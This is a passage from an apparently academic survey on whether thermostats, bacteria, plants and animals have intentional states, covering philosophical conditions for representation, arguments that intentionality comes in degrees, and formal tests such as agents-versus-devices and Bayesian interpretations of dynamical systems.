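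Evidence of flexibility doesn't meet Adams's condition, because a flexible plant could still lack concepts. Segundo-Ortin and Calvo's objections to the condition itself are more relevant. They argue that it assumes that cognition involves representation, which some theories of cognition deny, and they warn that it might restrict cognition to humans, since it is uncertain whether other animals have concepts. Both objections concern the word "cognition". Segundo-Ortin and Calvo prefer to define cognition by adaptive and flexible interaction with the environment, and a plant could have that without any state that is about anything. They could therefore be right that plants are cognitive even if plants have no intentional states.

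In an earlier paper, Adams and Rebecca Garrison (2013) proposed that a system is cognitive only if it can act for reasons of its own, which requires beliefs, desires or intentions. Elpidorou, in *Reasoning about the Mark of the Cognitive*, objects that this excludes some human cognitive behaviour. A patient known as DF, who had brain damage from carbon monoxide poisoning, could not report the angle of a slot, either in words or by turning another slot to match. Yet she easily posted a card through it when researchers asked her to. Elpidorou argues that posting the card was cognitive behaviour, since she could choose whether to act and could learn from her mistakes, but that her beliefs do not explain it. Adams and Garrison could answer that she intended to post the card, but they would find it harder to explain how she turned her hand to the right angle, because she apparently had no accurate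 belief about the angle.

### The verdicts compared

| Condition | Thermostat | Magnetotactic bacterium | Light-avoiding paramecium | Vervet monkey that sees an eagle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Selected behaviour (Millikan) | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Unity (Bennett) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Perceptual constancy (Burge) | No | No | No | Yes |
| Success pattern and constancy (de Souza Filho) | No | No | No | Yes |
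| Concepts (Adams) | No | No | No | Only if it has concepts |

Some of these verdicts come from the philosophers themselves, such as Bennett's on the thermostat and Burge's on the bacterium. The others, including the rest of the thermostat's column, are inferences from the definitions.

The thermostat fully meets none of the proposals, but it comes close to some. It fails Millikan's condition because engineers designed it and no natural process selected it, though it passes if a designer's purpose counts as a function. It can meet de Souza Filho's success pattern condition because it uses the state of its sensor as a proxy for room temperature. It fails the constancy condition because anything that heats the sensor, such as a nearby candle, changes the sensor's state whatever the room temperature is. A device that compared several sensors and discounted the one near the candle would come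 closer to having a constancy mechanism.

The disagreement about the bacterium and the paramecium is over which conditions to require, not how the organisms work. Millikan counts a state as a representation if it guides behaviour that selection favoured, while the others require more than a simple trigger. Bennett's verdict also depends on how much of a cell's behaviour we consider. Light avoidance on its own is one response to one kind of stimulus. If a cell used several unrelated receptors to detect different signs of the same danger and escape it, its behaviour as a whole might meet his condition.

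Bennett and Burge agree about all four cases, but an animal could meet Burge's condition without meeting Bennett's. Bennett imagines discovering that one simple mechanism links a fly's position to the movement of a chameleon's tongue. He thinks this would show that the chameleon was not acting on beliefs and desires. If the mechanism also tracked the fly's size as its distance changed, it would have a form of constancy, and its state could count as a representation under Burge's condition. These verdicts are compatible because Burge's condition is for perception and Bennett's is for belief and desire, and a chameleon could see a fly as being in a certain place without believing anything about it.

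The monkey passes every condition except possibly Adams's. De Souza Filho points out that vervets give the eagle call from different positions, distances and angles, and infers that a constancy mechanism helps to produce it. The inference is reasonable but not certain, since several separate triggers could produce the same call, a possibility his wording leaves open. A burglar alarm wired to a door contact, a motion detector and a microphone also enters the same state in response to different stimuli, but few people would say that it perceives a burglar. De Souza Filho admits that his account of constancy is rough, and a stricter one would have to explain why the alarm lacks constancy.

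### What a representation has to explain

Several of these proposals rely on a test that de Souza Filho calls the explanatory role criterion. We may call a state a representation only if doing so explains something we could not explain otherwise. The test is hard to meet, because with a complete wiring diagram of an animal we could trace every step from stimulus to movement without calling any state a representation.

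De Souza Filho argues that the wiring diagram explains why an animal ran, but explaining why running saved it also requires mentioning the predator. Suppose state *S* represents condition *C* and triggers behaviour *B*, whose goal is result *R*. If *C* holds and *B* is appropriate, *B* achieves *R* unless something else interferes. So the truth or falsity of *S* helps explain why *B* succeeded or failed.

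Burge thinks that this is not enough for the bacterium to represent anything. The function of its magnets, its normal environment and its sensitivity to magnetic forces already explain why its swimming succeeds. "Adding an odd use of the term 'representation' contributes nothing to explanation," he writes. De Souza Filho objects that this argument would count against any theory that explains representation in natural terms. Any such theory lets us replace the word "representation" with whatever it says representation consists in, but this doesn't show that there are no representations. He still agrees with Burge about the bacterium. One kind of stimulus always produces its response, so a generalisation about that stimulus already covers what the bacterium has done, will do and would have done in other circumstances.

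He argues that constancy makes the difference. An animal can see the same predator from the left or the right, at dawn or at noon, and the pattern of light reaching its eyes differs each time. A causal explanation has to follow a separate chain of events from each pattern, and a list of these chains would not show what they have in common. If we say the animal represents a predator, we can explain all its past escapes together. We can also predict that it will run from a predator it sees at an unfamiliar angle, and say what it would have done if the light had been worse.

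The problem with this argument is that a constancy mechanism can also be explained causally. If a neuroscientist describes a single circuit that produces the same output for any of these patterns of light, she has one causal explanation that covers them all, including patterns the animal has never met. Bennett could treat this as a reason to deny that the animal has beliefs about predators, at least if it showed no other behaviour towards them. De Souza Filho instead treats the circuit as a reason to say that the animal represents predators. He can reply that a description of the circuit leaves out the predator, and so does not explain why running succeeds. But a description of the bacterium's magnets also leaves out the oxygen, and he did not think that was enough to make the magnets representations.

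The test might also exclude far more than its users intend. De Souza Filho cites William Ramsey's book *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) in support of it. Tonneau, who reviewed the book, argued that Ramsey's analysis casts doubt on every concept of internal representation, and that scientists would do better without such concepts. If he is right, the test does not establish a lower limit. Anyone who is sure that human thoughts represent the world has a reason to think the test is too demanding when applied this strictly.

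### Whether the limits are arbitrary

Because each condition excludes some creatures, one might suspect that its author chose it to exclude them. Elpidorou raises this objection against Adams and Garrison. A chemical explanation of a bacterium's behaviour does not by itself show that the bacterium lacks reasons, since a complete physical explanation of a person's behaviour would not show that the person lacks them. Adams and Garrison accept this, so their argument depends on the premise that nothing is cognitive unless reasons explain its behaviour. To prove from this premise that bacteria are not cognitive, they have to support it without claiming that bacteria are obviously not cognitive, since their opponents deny that claim.

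De Souza Filho replies to the charge of arbitrariness that his two conditions fit together. The constancy condition concerns what produces a state, the success pattern condition concerns what the state leads to, and both help explain behaviour. He requires varied stimuli but not varied behaviour because, he says, we can already see what different movements have in common, since they are all directed at the same result. But we might equally say that we can see what the different stimuli have in common, since they all come from a predator. A better answer would appeal to mistakes, as when an animal runs from a harmless shadow just as it runs from a predator. No predator connects the two occasions, but if the animal took the shadow for a predator, they still have in common how the world seemed to it.

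Bennett thinks the unity condition is a matter of degree, so he does not need to defend an exact limit. He readily attributes beliefs and desires when thousands of different mechanisms serve one goal, and calls the attribution "permissible but not very good" when only a few do. His reason is that the more varied the mechanisms behind an animal's pursuit of food, the more we would miss by describing each of them separately.

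## Arguments that intentionality comes in degrees

Bennett treats his unity condition as a matter of degree, and other philosophers claim more generally that intentionality comes in degrees. They can mean three different things by this, and an argument for one may not support the others.

Philosophers who say that intentionality comes in degrees may mean that its boundary is vague. Some systems clearly have intentional states and some clearly lack them, but for others there is no correct yes-or-no answer. They may instead mean that intentionality is a single quantity, like mass, so that any two systems either have the same amount or one has more. Or they may mean that it has several dimensions and that there is no correct way to weigh them against each other. One creature can then exceed another in some respects and fall short in others, and there may be no answer to which has more intentionality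 overall.

Suppose, for example, that three imaginary creatures get scores out of ten for how many kinds of evidence they can use to detect the same thing, how far ahead they anticipate, and how many different actions they can base on what they detect.

| Creature | Kinds of evidence | Reach into the future | Range of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| B | 5 | 8 | 2 |
| C | 2 | 5 | 8 |

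Creatures A, B and C each have a total score of 15, so their totals don't rank them. Counting wins doesn't rank them either, since A beats B on two dimensions, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Counting evidence twice puts A first, counting reach twice puts B first, and counting actions twice puts C first. Without a reason to prefer one of these weightings, we cannot say which creature has the most intentionality. We can still say that a creature that scored nine on every dimension would outrank all three, and that a thermostat that scored one on every dimension would rank below them.

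### Enriching the thermostat

In his main argument for the graded view, Dennett starts with a simple thermostat and improves it step by step. He first grants the device about half a dozen beliefs, such as that the room is too cold or that the boiler is on, and then takes most of this back because nothing in the mechanism concerns heat in particular. We can say only that the thermostat believes some A is too F or too G, where what the letters stand for depends on what we connect it to.

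He then gives the device more ways to find out about the temperature. It gets an eye that can recognise huddled, shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and some knowledge of geography, so that if it learns that it is in Winnipeg in December, it can conclude that it is probably somewhere cold. Next he gives it more to do, such as choosing the boiler's fuel, buying it from the cheapest and most reliable dealer, and checking the weather stripping. Its states now follow from one another and serve as premises for further conclusions.

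Each addition to the thermostat rules out other jobs the device could do. We could attach the original thermostat to a water tank without changing anything inside it, but not the improved one, which also looks for shivering people. Dennett describes this as a shrinking set of models, meaning the subject matters that would make sense of everything the device does. Eventually only one model remains in practice, though never in principle, and we then say the device has beliefs about heat and about "this very room".

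On his account, the same holds for people. Hilary Putnam imagined a planet exactly like Earth except that what its people call water has a different chemical make-up. Someone who switched places with her double there would never notice. Her surroundings must therefore determine which of the two liquids her beliefs are about, because her internal organisation doesn't, just as the thermostat's connection to one boiler determines which boiler its state is about.

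A close fit with one environment is not enough for intentionality, because a key fits only one lock but isn't about that lock. Dennett can exclude the key because he also requires the system to change its state when its surroundings change. The key stays the same whichever door it is used on, while the improved thermostat would detect that someone had moved it and adjust.

A more serious problem is that Dennett's series mainly shows content becoming more specific, and a state with unspecific content still has content. Someone who believes there is an animal in the garden has a less specific belief than someone who believes there is a fox there, but she may believe it just as fully. The conclusion that the device gains intentionality as its content narrows depends on Dennett's further view that a state represents something only through its role in regulating behaviour. Searle rejects that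 view, so he can accept every step of the series and still say that the final device has only as-if intentionality.

### No first believer

Every human descends from single-celled organisms through a line in which each organism closely resembles its parents. If the earliest organisms had no beliefs and we do, there must apparently have been a first believer, whose parents had none. But it is hard to accept that a parent and child so alike could differ in this way.

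Pollack (2006), in the blog post *Rings and Bridges*, compares this puzzle to an argument that Dennett calls the Prime Mammal. The argument assumes that every mammal has a mammal for a mother and that there have been only finitely many mammals. The first premise means that even one mammal requires an endless line of them, which the second rules out, so there cannot be any mammals. Since there are mammals, the argument must be wrong somewhere, and the obvious premise to reject is the first, even though nobody could identify the mammal whose mother was not one. Pollack thinks that philosophers make a similar mistake when they see an unbridgeable gap between human minds and inanimate matter. He sees no reason why intentionality could not have appeared gradually, as organisms developed more complex interests and behaviour.

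Dennett also denies that evolution had to produce a special human kind of intentionality. He once suggested discussing a vending machine that accepts a worthless metal slug as a simple case of misrepresentation. Jerry Fodor called the case irrelevant, saying that a machine has only derived intentionality, while ours does not derive from anything. Dennett has never believed that people are such "Unmeant Meaners." If Dennett is right, no organism has underived intentionality, so there was never a first organism to have it.

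The evolutionary argument gives us good reason to think nobody could identify a first believer, but it doesn't show that belief comes in degrees. The boundary between mammals and their ancestors is vague too, yet a mouse isn't more of a mammal than a whale. An essay against essentialism on the website Edge claims that there is "no one instant" when an embryo becomes a person, and so suggests that it would be better, though still not ideal, to call the embryo a quarter human, then half human, then three quarters human. But the lack of a single instant doesn't give us a scale for measuring those fractions.

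There can also be a real distinction between having and lacking beliefs even if the boundary is vague. Some of our ancestors were borderline mammals, but that doesn't make lizards mammals. Similarly, the existence of borderline believers would not mean that a thermostat has beliefs.

A gradual process can produce a sudden change. A room cools little by little, but the thermostat turns on the furnace at 19 °C. Similarly, one small change in an animal's nervous system might complete its first constancy mechanism. By Burge's condition, that animal would represent things that its parents only reacted to. So people who believe in a threshold can accept that evolution proceeded by small steps. Dennett (2018) rejects giant leaps in evolution but still recognizes "landmark differences" between kinds of minds.

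Someone who thinks intentionality developed gradually also has to say what the steps were. In *Constructing a Naturalistic Theory of Intentionality*, van Hateren (2020) suggests that organisms contain a process that estimates their own fitness, roughly their prospects of surviving and reproducing, and that this estimate controls how fast they undergo small random changes. Parts of the process point to things in the world that affect fitness, and can do so incorrectly. Later in evolution, some of these parts come to point to similar parts in other organisms, and communication across a whole population then makes it possible to think about abstract things such as numbers. Because these are new abilities, the series looks more like a set of distinct steps than a continuous increase. The proposal is also speculative. As van Hateren acknowledges, there is no independent evidence yet that the process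 exists, and its simplest form falls short of intentionality as he defines it because it doesn't require a mind.

### How far ahead a state reaches

In *A Continuum of Intentionality*, Sims (2021) proposes measuring intentionality on a single scale, by how far into the future a state's content reaches. He was responding to Adams, who held that cognition requires concepts. Sims agrees that cognition requires intentionality, but he places states with concepts, such as beliefs, at the strong end of the continuum and allows much simpler states at the weak end.

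A state at the weak end depends on a regularity in which condition A usually comes before condition B. The organism has picked up this regularity through evolution or learning, so when it detects A, it prepares for B. For example, some wild strains of baker's yeast prefer to feed on glucose but can feed on another sugar, galactose. When glucose runs low, they begin making what they need to digest galactose, up to 3.8 hours before the glucose is gone. The preparation uses energy now but benefits the yeast later. If the glucose level dipped slightly in a place with plenty of it, the yeast would prepare for a shortage that never came, and on this account its state would be inaccurate.

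Sims sets a lower limit on this continuum by excluding reactions that only correct a present disturbance, such as a thermostat's response after a room has cooled. He also excludes a robot that learns to anticipate events, because it has no equivalent of the metabolism on which every part of a living cell depends. At the strong end, people plan years ahead, sometimes for a time after their own deaths, and can imagine a future without acting on it. Sims finds no sharp line between the weak and strong ends.

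The measure gives odd results for particular states. A goalkeeper's belief that the ball is about to go to her left concerns something less than a second away, while the yeast is preparing for something hours away, so by reach alone the yeast's state would have far more intentionality. Comparing the furthest that each organism can reach would put the goalkeeper ahead, since she can also plan for her retirement, but it gives odd results for other organisms. A tree that drops its leaves as the days shorten is preparing for months of winter, while a spider stalking a fly may look only minutes ahead. Few people would conclude that the tree is closer than the spider to having beliefs.

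Some human beliefs, such as that Caesar crossed the Rubicon or that seven is a prime number, aren't about the future at all, and they are no weaker for that. Sims could reply that such beliefs can guide action at any later time, but that concerns when a person can use a belief, not how far into the future its content extends.

He treats reach into the future as one rough guide among several. The others include the format of a representation and whether its parts can recombine into new representations, and he assumes that these vary largely independently. This makes his view more plausible, but it also means that his single quantity is only one dimension of several, so there may be no complete ranking from least to most intentional, as with the invented creatures.

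### Having part of a belief

The most convincing examples of intentionality coming in degrees are human beliefs. Schwitzgebel's *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief* (2002) holds that to believe something is to be disposed to act, feel and think in the ways we associate with that belief. Someone who believes there is beer in her fridge will tend to say so when asked, go to the fridge when she wants a beer, feel surprised if she finds none, and conclude that the fridge isn't empty. No single disposition is necessary. Someone with all of them has the belief and someone with none lacks it, but many people have only some.

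In one of Schwitzgebel's examples, a student called Ellen sincerely agrees that all Spanish nouns ending in "a" are feminine, yet she correctly uses words such as "anarquista" as masculine when they refer to a man. We can say that she believes the rule if we want to know which side she would take in a debate, but we should say that she doesn't if we want to know whether she will make embarrassing mistakes in conversation. Schwitzgebel thinks that she is in between believing the rule and not believing it, and that once we have described all her dispositions, there is no further fact about what she really believes.

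In-between belief is different from low confidence. Someone who is 60 per cent sure that a candidate will win feels some doubt whenever she considers the question. Ellen may feel no doubt either when she agrees with the rule or when she remembers a counterexample. If we averaged these two states and said she was 60 per cent sure, we would describe a state of mind she is never in.

Schwitzgebel gives a more troubling example in *Acting Contrary to Our Professed Beliefs*. Juliet, a white philosophy professor, argues sincerely that all races are equally intelligent. Yet she is more surprised when a black student makes an insightful comment than when a white or Asian student does. Aaron Zimmerman and Tamar Gendler would say that she believes what she argues for and that something other than belief causes her automatic reactions. Gendler calls this state "alief". Some other philosophers say that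 people like Juliet believe what their behaviour suggests, others that they switch between two beliefs, and others that they hold both at once.

Schwitzgebel replies that we praise and criticise Juliet partly as we would someone with the belief and partly as we would someone without it. We can praise her for weighing the evidence well, but not for having deep egalitarian convictions. Gendler's distinction helps explain why argument may change what Juliet says but not how she reacts. But we needn't reserve the word "belief" for what she says, since her reactions also affect how she grades students and judges job applicants.

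Schwitzgebel thinks other theories of belief should allow for in-between cases too. For example, if a belief is a state with a certain causal role, a state may fill only part of that role. If someone has a belief when they fit a pattern that Dennett's intentional stance picks out, they may fit it only partly. There are different ways to fall short, so belief varies along several dimensions, and Schwitzgebel warns that a single number will often describe an in-between case badly.

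Ellen and Juliet, however, fully have countless other beliefs. Their cases show that having a particular belief can be a matter of degree, but they don't settle whether being a believer at all is. Schwitzgebel offered his account as a guide to describing human beings, so applying it to animals requires a further argument. Malcolm's dog, barking up the wrong tree, has some of the dispositions of a person who thinks the cat is up there, but it cannot say so. Schwitzgebel excuses people who physically can't speak, and it isn't clear whether the same excuse applies to a dog.

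Schwitzgebel's account weakens Davidson's argument that a creature needs many general beliefs about trees to have any belief about a tree. In one of his examples, a child has read that the Pilgrims landed at Plymouth Rock in 1620 but isn't sure what Pilgrims were. She knows enough to answer a question about the date but not enough to conclude that Europeans landed there. Because she lacks related beliefs, saying that she believes the Pilgrims landed there in 1620 is less accurate, but not completely wrong. A dog that knows little about trees could be in a similar position.

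### Directedness without content

The philosophers Daniel Hutto and Erik Myin instead see a break between being directed at the world and having content. In 2013 they argued that a simple organism can respond to particular things without representing them as being any way at all. Hutto and Glenda Satne later argued that natural selection and learning explain which things an organism is directed at, while content arises from social practices, especially those involving language. Schlicht and Starzak (2019) point out that defenders of such views accept that more sophisticated thinking involves content.

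A magnetotactic bacterium in the wrong hemisphere swims up towards the oxygen. Millikan would say that its magnets misrepresent the way to safety. Hutto and Myin could say instead that selection has directed the bacterium at oxygen-poor water, and that its behaviour fails even though none of its states is false.

O'Brien and Opie (2015), in *Intentionality lite or analog content?*, object that this revives behaviourism, which tried to explain what animals do by their history of stimuli and responses. They argue that the stimuli an animal receives from moment to moment are too limited to explain its varied and specific behaviour unless it also represents its surroundings. They add that natural selection may explain why there are animals that can avoid traps, but not how they do so.

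O'Brien and Opie agree with Hutto and Satne that we need a form of intentionality weaker than belief, but they think it has analog content, as a map or an X-ray image does. Differences in brightness across an X-ray represent differences in bone density because the two vary in the same pattern. The image can be accurate or inaccurate without stating a proposition, and the ability to represent propositions may develop fully only in creatures with language. Coelho Mollo (2015), in *Being Clear on Content*, also argues that cognitive science relies on a kind of content that need not belong to beliefs or desires, and that Hutto and Satne leave no room for it.

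The charge of behaviourism is stronger for a vervet monkey, which can respond to an eagle seen in many different ways, than for the bacterium, which responds to only one kind of stimulus. Both sides could therefore be partly right, if bacteria have directedness but no content and monkeys have analog content.

Analog content may also be too easy to have. The bend of a thermostat's metal strip varies in the same pattern as the temperature, but it could match the rising water level in a tank equally well. O'Brien and Opie concede that resemblance leaves content somewhat indefinite, though they think it is often definite enough, as when a doctor diagnoses cancer from an X-ray. But the doctor already knows what the X-ray is an image of. To exclude the thermostat, O'Brien and Opie would need a further condition on how a system uses the resemblance.

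Contentless directedness might even support Dennett's view. In *Two Improvements to the Intentional Stance Theory*, Slors (2015) suggests that the reality of intentional states should rest on this directedness as well as on patterns of behaviour. An organism would then be directed at things whether or not anyone took the intentional stance towards it.

### Agents that do not think

Pursuing a goal may not require representing it. Fulda (2013), in *Bacteria Cognition and Natural Agency*, criticises the assumption that goal-directed behaviour requires something like a desire for the goal and beliefs about how to reach it. According to his later paper *Natural Agency*, this assumption implies that bacteria either are mere automata or have full cognition, and neither description fits them.

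Fulda instead defines agency as the capacity to respond to affordances, the opportunities for action that an organism's surroundings offer. Bacteria have this capacity, and their behaviour is too adaptive for them to be mere machines. But they lack what he calls open-ended responsiveness to rational norms. A person who learns that her food is poisoned can refuse to eat it, warn others or wonder who poisoned it, and almost anything else she learns could change what it makes sense for her to do. Bacteria don't have this range of responses, so he classes them as adaptive agents but not cognitive ones.

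He places adaptive and cognitive agents on one continuum of agency. A numerical measure of agency could therefore rank a bacterium above a thermostat without implying that either has beliefs. It is harder to say how open-ended an animal's responses must be for the animal to count as a cognitive agent. People ignore many good reasons, and a hunting animal can take account of far more than a bacterium but far less than a person. If responsiveness to reasons also comes in degrees, the boundary of cognition may be vague, even though bacteria clearly fall outside it.

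## Formal tests of when a system counts as an agent

Dennett held that a system is a believer if the intentional stance predicts its behaviour well, but he gave no formal way to calculate this. Several groups have since tried to express the idea mathematically. Some ask whether a description in terms of goals is simpler than a mechanical one, and others ask whether a system's internal states change as beliefs would. A more recent proposal measures how much better than chance a system does at reaching a goal.

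### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two ways of describing the same behaviour. A device description states what the system does in response to each input. An agent description states a goal, and we predict what the system will do by working out which actions would best achieve it. The agents usually take one of the best actions, but with a small probability they take some other action by mistake.

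An observer records the system's inputs and outputs and considers many descriptions of it, some as a device and others as an agent. Each description gives a probability to the observed outputs. Let *D* be the weighted average of these probabilities over the device descriptions, and *A* the weighted average over the agent descriptions. The observer starts with a probability of one half that the system is an agent. By Bayes' rule, the probability after seeing the behaviour is *A* / (*A* + *D*).

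The ideal version of the test gives shorter descriptions more weight. A description that takes *n* bits to write in a chosen programming language gets a weight of 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the weight.

Suppose we consider only two descriptions of a system, one as an agent and one as a device, and both predict its behaviour equally well. If each takes 12 bits, they have equal weight, and the probability that the system is an agent is 0.5. If the agent description takes 12 bits and the device description takes 20, the agent description has 2⁸, or 256, times the weight, and the probability is 256/257, or about 0.996.

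A thermostat resembles the first case. It can be described as a device ("if the temperature is below the setting, start heating") or as an agent ("keep the temperature close to the setting"). These descriptions are about equally simple, so Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on the borderline. The Go-playing program AlphaGo is more like the second case. It contains a neural network that plays well even without searching ahead. A mechanical description of this network would be a huge list of apparently arbitrary numbers, whereas the agent description, "it wants to win at Go", is very short.

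Orseau and colleagues discuss both cases informally, without calculating a probability for either. The Go example also depends on how long we watch. We can't predict from the goal of winning which of several good moves the network will choose, or when it will blunder, but we can from the full list of numbers. The list's length counts against the device description only once, while every move the agent description fails to predict counts against that description. After enough games, the device description would be more probable.

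A probability of 0.5 means that the observer has no reason to prefer either description of the thermostat, not that the thermostat is half an agent. The test therefore supports the graded view less than its scale from 0 to 1 might suggest.

### Six paths through a grid

Orseau and colleagues tried the method on a triangle moving around a small grid with walls and four coloured balloons. They described the triangle both as a device that chose its next move using only its last move and what was directly in front of it, and as an agent with the goal of reaching one of the balloons. The table gives the negative natural logarithm of the path's probability under each description, so a lower number means a better prediction.

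| Path | Device cost | Agent cost | Probability of agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.01 | 37.48 | Below 0.001 |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 | Below 0.001 |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 | 0.999 |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, when 36 would do | 83.53 | 72.04 | Above 0.999 |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.49 | 30.30 | Above 0.999 |
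| Random moves for 100 steps | 141.64 | 144.11 | 0.08 |

These verdicts are sensible, but the experimenters steered the triangle themselves, so there was no independent fact about whether it was an agent. The calculation matches intuition on six simple paths, but Orseau and colleagues did not compare it with other people's judgments.

The verdicts also depend on which descriptions the observer considers. For the path that changes direction, the agent description wins if agents can switch goals. If they must keep one goal throughout, the agent cost rises to 92.14 and the device description wins. Similarly, the triangle that turns at walls might have the goal of avoiding them, but the only goals on the list were balloons.

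### The choice of language

The probability also depends on the choice of programming language. In the invented example, a language that needed 8 more bits to express goals, but no more to describe devices, would bring the probability back from 0.996 to 0.5, even though the system's behavior would be the same. More evidence usually reduces the effect of such choices, but not when both descriptions make the same predictions.

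A further difficulty is that a general-purpose language can express a planner, a program that takes a goal and works out the best actions. We can therefore turn any agent description into a device description by adding the planner to the goal. The 20-bit device description in the example might be the 12-bit goal with an 8-bit planner attached. Describing something as an agent can therefore never save more bits than the length of the planner, however purposeful the behaviour.

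Orseau and colleagues suggest weakening this limit by also penalising descriptions that take a long time to run. But the time an agent description spends on planning is not penalised, so almost everything might then look like an agent. They propose compensating by, for example, doubling the penalty for each bit of a goal. This may be reasonable, but it is a decision about scoring rather than a discovery about the system. They accept that the result is relative to an observer with particular background knowledge and limited computing power.

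### States that change as beliefs would

Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021), in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, take a different approach, which requires knowing how the system works inside. They ask whether we can consistently treat its internal states as beliefs. An interpretation has two parts:

- an interpretation map, which assigns to each internal state a belief, meaning a set of probabilities for some hidden feature of the world, and
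- a model, which states how the hidden feature changes and how it produces the system's inputs.

The interpretation is consistent if, whenever an input moves the system into a new state, the belief assigned to that state is the one Bayes' rule gives from the old belief and the input.

One of their examples is a machine that stores only how many more times it has received one input than another. To use invented numbers, suppose the inputs are heads and tails from a coin that lands heads either two thirds or one third of the time. Each head doubles the odds that the coin favors heads, and each tail halves them. We can therefore interpret a reading of *n* as the belief that these odds are 2ⁿ to 1. At a reading of 3, the odds are 8 to 1. Another head raises the reading to 4, doubling the odds to 16 to 1, as Bayes' rule requires.

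But we could also suppose that the coin lands heads either three quarters or one quarter of the time. A reading of *n* would then stand for odds of 3ⁿ to 1, and this interpretation is just as consistent. A counter at a shop door that goes up when someone enters and down when someone leaves works the same way, with no coin involved. Virgo and colleagues accept that a system's internal workings cannot determine which interpretation is correct. They leave open whether something else could, such as its designer's intention or what evolution selected it for, as Millikan would argue.

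A system can update its beliefs consistently using a false model of its surroundings, so the approach allows for misrepresentation. However, the test is too easy to satisfy in one respect, because every machine has a trivial interpretation in which its beliefs never change. It is also too hard, because a machine with finitely many states has only trivial interpretations if it has even a tiny chance of jumping from any state to any other, whatever the input. With a little random noise of this kind, even a very good counter would no longer count as having beliefs about the coin.

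Biehl and Virgo (2022), in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs*, extend the approach to goals. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a standard way of describing a decision problem in which the agent cannot see everything that matters. It specifies:

- the hidden states of the world,
- the available actions,
- how likely each action is to lead to each new hidden state and each new input, and
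- a reward for taking each action in each hidden state.

An action is optimal if it gives the highest expected total reward, with later rewards counting for less. By their definition, a system is an agent under an interpretation if its beliefs update consistently and it always takes the optimal action given its current belief. The reward exists only in the interpretation, so the system never has to receive it.

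Biehl and Virgo show that a system can meet their definition of an agent by building one from a decision problem with a known solution. The machine's state is a number between 0 and 1 that represents the probability that the world is in one of two hidden states. The machine switches from one action to the other at about 0.119. Few real systems are this exact. People often misjudge probabilities and make poor choices, so failing to meet the definition is not evidence that something lacks beliefs. Biehl and Virgo say that they chose these strict requirements for precision rather than realism, and that other definitions of an agent are possible.

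### Thermostats and doorstops

In *A "Good Regulator Theorem" for Embodied Agents*, Virgo, Biehl and colleagues (2025) prove that whenever a system keeps itself or its surroundings within some acceptable range, an observer can interpret it as having beliefs about its surroundings and updating them. The theorem applies directly to thermostats. It uses possibilities instead of probabilities, so a belief is a set of conditions that the world might be in.

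Suppose a thermostat keeps a room between 19 °C and 25 °C. The room is between 19 °C and 22 °C when the switch is closed, and between 21 °C and 25 °C when it is open. Once the switch and the room are in one of these combinations, they always stay within them. We can then say that when its switch is closed, the thermostat believes the room is between 19 °C and 22 °C. If McCarthy's candle heats the sensor, the switch may open in a room at 15 °C, and the thermostat has a false belief. But an observer could instead choose a model that includes candles or concerns only the sensor, so the theorem doesn't settle what the thermostat is wrong about.

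The theorem also applies to a doorstop, which has only one internal state. An observer can say the doorstop believes that the door is in one of the positions that will keep it open, but this belief never changes. Virgo and colleagues contrast the doorstop with a detective, whose beliefs change as she examines clues and questions witnesses. They suggest that the important difference is how closely a system's states are intertwined with its environment, and that many systems lie between these two. They don't yet have a measure of this, and anyone using the theorem to support a graded view would need one.

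### A goal for every behaviour

McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2025), in *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, consider only a system's behaviour, not its internal states. They pair the system with an imagined environment in which success can occur at any step. If the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of succeeding at least once, we may describe it as believing it is in that environment and wanting to succeed there.

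They prove that every system fits some description of this kind, and that any deterministic (non-random) behaviour is the only optimal behaviour in some imagined environment. That environment can be one where the system permanently loses any chance of success as soon as it does anything else. Dennett's lectern could then believe that it will fail forever if it moves. The companion paper *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2025) concludes that this calls into question whether agents and non-agents can be told apart in this way, even in principle.

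The result is a problem for any test that asks only whether some goal fits. It is less of a problem for the comparison of agents and devices, which favours simple goals. A goal such as "do exactly what this system does" has to specify the system's whole behaviour, so it will usually be at least as long as the device description. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework cannot rank attributions, and so leaves out Dennett's point that the intentional stance is much more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect that the solution involves the limits on what a system can remember and compute.

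Beliefs are also hard to separate from goals in their framework. Imagine someone who needs to succeed only once and doesn't know whether she already has. She should act as though she hasn't, because if she has, her action makes no difference. She will therefore act the same way whether she is certain that she hasn't succeeded or thinks she probably has, and an observer who sees only her actions cannot tell which she believes.

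Davidson's problem about the dog and the oldest tree reappears here. In an example from McGregor and colleagues, a person believes that a jar holds seven biscuits but has no belief that this number squared is 49. Both beliefs would be true in the same circumstances, so the framework treats them as one. At best, it identifies which possibilities a system acts as though it has ruled out, which is close to Stalnaker's view of what a belief's content is.

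### Search efficiency

In *Cognition All the Way Down 2.0*, Chis-Ciure and Levin propose comparing very different organisms by measuring how efficiently each solves a problem. This is their answer to Adams's charge that biologists describe cells in metaphors. They work in basal cognition, a research programme that studies cognitive capacities in cells, plants and other organisms with simple nervous systems or none.

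A problem is defined by five things: the system's possible states, the moves between them, the moves that are physically impossible, a way of scoring states, and how far ahead the system can look. Each move has a cost. The search efficiency *K* is the base-10 logarithm of the average cost of reaching a goal state by random moves divided by the system's average cost of reaching it. A *K* of 0 means the system does no better than chance, and a *K* of 2 means random moves cost 100 times as much on average.

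Their first case is *Dictyostelium*, an amoeba that crawls towards a chemical signal. It covers 100 micrometres, about ten times its own length, in roughly 100 seconds. From measurements of how amoebas wander without a signal, they estimate that a random walk would take 15,000 to 20,000 seconds to cover the same distance. The amoeba is 150 to 200 times faster, which gives a *K* of 2.18 to 2.30. Another common formula for random walks halves the estimated time and gives a *K* of 1.88 to 2.00, so the result doesn't depend much on which formula is used.

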